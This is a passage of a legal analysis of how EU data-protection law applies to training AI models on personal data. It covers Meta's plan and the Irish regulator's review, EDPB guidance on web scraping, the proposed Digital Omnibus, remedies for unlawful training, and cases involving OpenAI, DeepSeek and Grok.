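After the opinion came out, Meta revised its plan to train on European users' posts and gave the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) new documents. Other authorities commented, and the DPC made recommendations. Six days before training was due to start on 27 May 2025, the DPC (2025) listed the changes Meta had made, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form that had been available for over a year, de-identification, and filters on both training data and outputs. The plan covered only adults' public posts.

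Several of these measures match the EDPB's list. The notices and the form are less useful to someone who has no account but is named in a friend's post. The DPC did not declare the training lawful. It required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, and said it would continue to monitor the company.

On 23 May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected a German consumer association's urgent application to stop Meta's training. After a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It reasoned that training required large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive means would work as well. In the balancing test, it relied partly on Opinion 28/2024 and gave weight to the restriction to public posts, the removal of direct identifiers, and users' ability to object or make their posts private.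 It accepted that the data could include sensitive information and data about minors. The ruling is good evidence that a developer can pass the test at very large scale, but it came in interim proceedings and does not bind courts elsewhere.

Most of Ireland's work on AI has been less public. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the DPC engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies bring products to the regulator before launch, when changing the design is still easy, but outsiders see little of the reasoning behind each outcome.

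Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents could reach through users' accounts. On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) said that such training does not comply with the GDPR and called it "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". The companies, which it did not name, promised not to train on these messages. Several also committed not to train on special category data.

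The balancing test helps to explain the result, although the statement does not go through the three steps. People who write to a friend are unlikely to know that the friend has connected an agent to the inbox, and they have no practical chance to object. Unlike forum members, they never made their words public. Since the DPC obtained commitments rather than issuing a formal decision, no court has tested its view.

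### What the draft scraping guidelines add

The opinion gave authorities a list of factors but few worked cases. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, go further. They cover private organisations that scrape data from external sources or reuse a scraped dataset, but not companies that train on their own data, so they would not have settled Meta's case. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the EDPB may still change the text.

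PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) details the examples. Users can reasonably expect scraping on a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit it and tells them that others may scrape their posts. They cannot reasonably expect it on another platform, where the operator blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and says that it does not permit AI development with user data. For the forum developer, the choice of forums could therefore matter more than a small improvement in the filter's accuracy. However, the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

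Two further examples show how the balancing test might be decided. A company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator, with no extra safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company that builds a text system generally can if it uses only freely accessible content that people manifestly made public, leaves out protected copyright material, guards against memorisation and discloses its sources. The second company's conditions may be hard to meet, because the taskforce concedes that nobody can check scraped items individually.

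The draft also addresses sensitive data, which the opinion had left aside. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment that applied the ban on processing such data to a search engine "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can help a developer that collects sensitive data only incidentally and takes measures to prevent its collection and dissemination. If the forum developer later finds a health record among its pages, it should delete the record. This is not a general exemption, and a developer that deliberately scrapes a health forum could not use it.

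The EDPB lists excluding certain categories of data both as a way to comply with data minimisation and as a possible mitigating measure. Only safeguards that go beyond what the law requires count as mitigating measures in the balancing test. Developers therefore need to know when an exclusion is no longer compulsory, but the EDPB leaves that to be decided case by case.

### Too vague or too permissive?

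The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) complains that start-ups face legal uncertainty and "fragmented national enforcement". The opinion does little to help them because it repeatedly answers "case by case". It does not tell a start-up whether a 99% filter is good enough, for example, and two national authorities might disagree. The draft guidelines have also drawn criticism. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but argues that its requirements do not always reflect this. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Caught in the web*, thinks that "the bar remains high".

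The best reason to avoid a fixed threshold is that it would treat 20,000 gardeners' names and 20,000 phone numbers from a domestic violence forum alike. But this does not justify how few examples the Opinion gives. The draft guidelines partly make up for this. Ireland's regulator can also give individual answers before launch, though mainly to companies with their European headquarters there.

Privacy campaigners object that the test lets companies take data first and leaves people to object. In May 2025 the group noyb demanded that Meta ask users for consent, arguing that if Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, it should not be able to do so for AI training. The EDPB holds that no legal basis ranks above another, and the Cologne judges saw no equally effective alternative. Noyb's argument is strongest for first-party data, because Meta can ask its users. A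 company that scrapes the web cannot realistically ask millions of strangers, so requiring consent would in practice ban most large-scale scraping of personal data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI, and Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in training.

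The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the first provision, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The member states also rejected it in April 2026, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September, a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council included it again as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it.

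On 21 October, the Council nevertheless agreed on a position that includes the article. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although Germany's reported objections concerned cookies and trade secrets rather than AI training. The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

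noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, with no real new safeguards. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as keeping the balancing test, because the text refers to legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test. This reading seems more natural. Noyb's stronger argument is that the safeguards the Council mentions largely repeat existing duties.

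*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne defended the wider package as a way to cut compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation". The law firm Osborne Clarke expected the Commission's proposals to bring more legal certainty without fundamentally changing policy. Noyb thinks large American companies that already hold decades of personal data would benefit most. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

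If the balancing test stays, certainty will improve only modestly. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the Commission's article "clarifies, but it does not transform", and points out that objecting achieves little once a model has learned from the data. The forum developer would have a clearer right to invoke legitimate interest, but that was never its main difficulty, and it would still have to justify the 20,000 identifiers.

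The rules on sensitive data could make more difference. Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen describes it, a training set could contain such data only incidentally, and the developer would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Developers would then have a statutory rule, where they now have only a draft guideline and an analogy with search engines.

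## Deciding what follows from unlawful training

Ireland's last question was what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB uses "unlawful" here to mean only that the developer breached the principle of lawfulness in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR and had no valid legal basis under Article 6. A developer that had a legal basis but hid the training from the people concerned would have broken the transparency rules, and the EDPB does not analyse what that would mean for the model. It cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that missing paperwork, such as a record of processing, does not by itself make processing unlawful.

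Suppose an authority finds that a second filter could have removed 18,000 of the forum developer's 20,000 remaining identifiers without making the assistant worse. The developer then had no legal basis for training on those 18,000.

### What an authority can order

The authority could fine the developer, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. It can order erasure on its own initiative, and people whose data the developer processed unlawfully can also request it under Article 17. But an authority that finds a breach does not have to take a corrective measure if none is necessary, as the Court held in a 2024 judgment that the EDPB cites.

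Deleting the 18,000 identifiers from the dataset would be easy, but it would not change the model, which could still output any it had memorised. The EDPB therefore lets authorities consider what the developer can do to repair the breach, and gives retraining as its example. The forum developer could train a new model on the cleaned pages and retire the old one, in which case an order to erase the old model would add little.

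When judging whether a measure is proportionate, authorities may consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The EDPB does not rank these factors, and they can conflict. For example, 18,000 identifiers are a small part of a very large scrape, which favours a mild measure, but leaking even one could put someone in danger.

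Financial feasibility is the most awkward factor. An erasure order costs a developer more if it has spent more on the model, so the largest models could be the best protected. An authority can avoid this by comparing the cost with the developer's means, since a company that could pay for one training run can often pay for another.

### When the developer deploys the model itself

If the developer puts the assistant online with some of the identifiers still in its parameters, it has to show a legal basis for this processing too. If the authority has already ordered it to delete the 18,000 identifiers, the developer may not continue processing them in the deployed model. It would probably have to take the assistant offline until it has retrained the model, although the EDPB does not say this explicitly.

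Without such an order, the EDPB says the authority has to decide case by case whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the missing legal basis for training affects deployment. It adds that if the developer relies on legitimate interest for deployment, the legitimate interest assessment must take the earlier breach into account, for instance because it raises the risks for people or because they would not expect the later use.

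So unlawful training does not automatically make deployment unlawful. The forum developer would still struggle to meet the necessity test. If it did not need the 18,000 identifiers to train the assistant, it hardly needs them to run it. It could reply that retraining is now the only way to remove them and costs too much, but an authority that accepted this would let the developer benefit from its own breach. The EDPB gives no example of a deployment that stays lawful after the same company trained the model unlawfully, so it is hard to know what one would look like.

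### When another company deploys it

Suppose a housing charity licenses the assistant and runs it on its own servers to answer tenants' questions. The charity did not scrape any data, but if it is a controller, it must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. An authority should first establish what the charity and the developer are each responsible for, since they may be joint controllers, and then examine each separately.

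The EDPB expects the charity to have made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained the model lawfully. How detailed this must be depends partly on the risks that deployment creates for the people in the training data. A charity that follows the opinion would check and record:

- where the training data came from, and whether any of it originated in a data breach;
- whether an authority or court has found that the developer infringed the GDPR, and what it ordered;
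- whether personal data remains in the model, and what leakage tests have found;
- which filters or access limits the developer built in, and whether the charity could get round them;
- how the developer would notify the charity if it had to erase data, which Article 19 may require;
- how the nature and severity of any breach affect the charity's own balancing test.

The second check is the easiest to make, and skipping it is the hardest to excuse because the EDPB considers that a deployer "could not ignore" an infringement once a regulator or court has found one. The other checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and a small charity has little power to make a developer disclose what it scraped from the web. The EDPB does not say what a deployer should do if the developer refuses to answer. Choosing another model is the safe course, but only if its developer is more open.

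Providers of high-risk AI systems must draw up a declaration of conformity under the AI Act, which includes a statement that the system complies with EU data protection law. Because providers make this statement about their own products, the EDPB says it may not be a conclusive finding of compliance, though authorities may take it into account. The charity might not receive a declaration at all, because an assistant that answers routine questions from tenants is unlikely to count as high-risk.

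### When the model is anonymous before deployment

The developer might instead make sure the model is anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can demonstrate that running the assistant involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the EDPB considers that the unlawful training should not affect later use by the developer or the charity. The earlier breach also does not make it unlawful to process the questions that tenants type in. An authority would examine the evidence of anonymity and would not accept the developer's claim alone.

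The objection to this is that the developer keeps what it gained by breaking the law. It could scrape the forums without a legal basis, train a model on the posts, remove the personal data from it and sell it. A competitor that had asked people for consent or paid for cleaner data would have spent more to build the same product.

According to the EDPB, authorities can still take corrective measures for the original training, and can also intervene over the anonymisation, which is itself processing of personal data. The developer must also prove that the model is anonymous, which is difficult for a large language model. The GDPR exists mainly to protect people, and if the model contains nothing about the forum members, deleting it would not make them any safer.

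This is a good legal answer, but it relies on fines to deter the next developer. If unlawful training saves a company 50 million euros and the chance of a final fine is one in five, the fine would have to exceed 250 million euros for the breach to lose money on average. The GDPR caps such fines at 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover above 6.25 billion euros could face one that large.

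The EDPB also leaves it unclear whether an authority could order a developer to delete an anonymous model that was trained unlawfully. It says that authorities may apply the usual corrective measures to the original training, which include erasing the model, but that the unlawful training should not affect the operation of an anonymous model. It also does not discuss a developer that uses its unlawfully trained model to write the training text for a new, anonymous model.

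National law may be stricter. In a footnote, the EDPB mentions Article 2-decies of Italy's data protection code, which bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. In Italy, the forum developer might therefore be unable to keep using its dataset after paying a fine, even if another country's authority would have allowed it. The article refers to data, so it might not apply to a model that contains no personal data. Unlawful training can also have consequences under criminal law, civil liability law and the AI Act.

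### Italy's fine on OpenAI

No European authority appears to have ordered a developer to erase a model because it was trained without a legal basis. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, came closest to punishing unlawful training in the EDPB's sense. Its case began with a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April after the company offered to cooperate.

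OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting users opt out of training and introducing age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Much later, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced in December, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

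Only one of the five alleged breaches concerned the legal basis for training, namely that OpenAI had not proved it had identified one before it started. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the others as failing to report a data breach, having shortcomings in the privacy policy, lacking age verification, and not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The sanctions the court describes did not require OpenAI to erase or retrain anything.

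OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The Irish DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before it imposed the fine.

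The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing breaches. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which pending cases move to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The judge added that an authority's power to act should not depend on first working out what kind of breach took place.

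Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the DPC will take up the allegations, so that the case file "merely changes hands". AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that the DPC can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If it cannot, the ruling leaves no authority able to act on breaches from the launch period that had already ended. The second view identifies a gap in the judgment, which explains why the Garante lost its power but not how Ireland acquired it. There is no public sign that the Garante has appealed.

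A company that wanted to deploy one of OpenAI's models in early 2025 had to consider a regulator's finding against OpenAI. A court has since annulled that finding without examining its substance, and no court has held that the training was lawful. The EDPB's advice to deployers does not cover this situation.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days. According to its press release *Intelligenza artificiale*, it asked the two companies behind the chatbot for information, judged their reply wholly insufficient and limited their processing the same day. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), took effect as soon as the companies received it and left any further measures until the investigation ended.

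The DeepSeek order is a limitation on processing, one of the milder measures on the EDPB's list. It concerns the data of people who use the service and does not decide whether DeepSeek trained its models lawfully. The Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a press summary from July 2026, mentions the order but does not report a final outcome.

Accounts differ on how effective Italy's block on DeepSeek has been. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". Il Sole 24 Ore called the Garante's claim to have blocked the service optimistic. It reported that the Garante was seeking help from the communications authority, or even a special law, because DeepSeek has no seat in Europe. An order to erase a model would be even harder to enforce, because DeepSeek has published its models for download and deleting the company's own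 copies would leave everyone else's in use.

About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to AI-Regulation. It points out that, under the Rome ruling, if DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognized shortly before one of these authorities issued a fine, that authority and all the others would lose the case.

### Ireland's inquiry into Grok

When X agreed in September 2024 to stop training Grok on the disputed posts, it also deleted the data it had used, according to Pinsent Masons. The Data Protection Commission (2025) nevertheless opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into the use of European users' public posts to train generative AI models, particularly Grok. It is examining whether the processing was lawful and transparent, among other questions.

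The inquiry could be the first full test of the EDPB's framework. X has deleted the posts, but a model already trained on them may still contain personal data. If the DPC finds the training unlawful, it will have to decide whether deleting the data was enough or whether X must also take measures concerning the model. It will also have to establish what X and xAI were each responsible for, because xAI developed Grok but the inquiry concerns X. The DPC has not announced a decision.

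In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry, this one into sexualised images that people apparently made with Grok. It concerns the model's output, so it may well end without a ruling on the training data.

The DPC has continued to get results through requests. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing Politico, reports that X confirmed in November 2026 that it had suspended training on information its AI agent, Grok Bot, collected about other people, after a request from the DPC. A request can stop training within weeks, whereas the inquiry into the posts has lasted more than a year and a half. But X suspended only further use of the information, and the article does not mention any change to models already trained on it.
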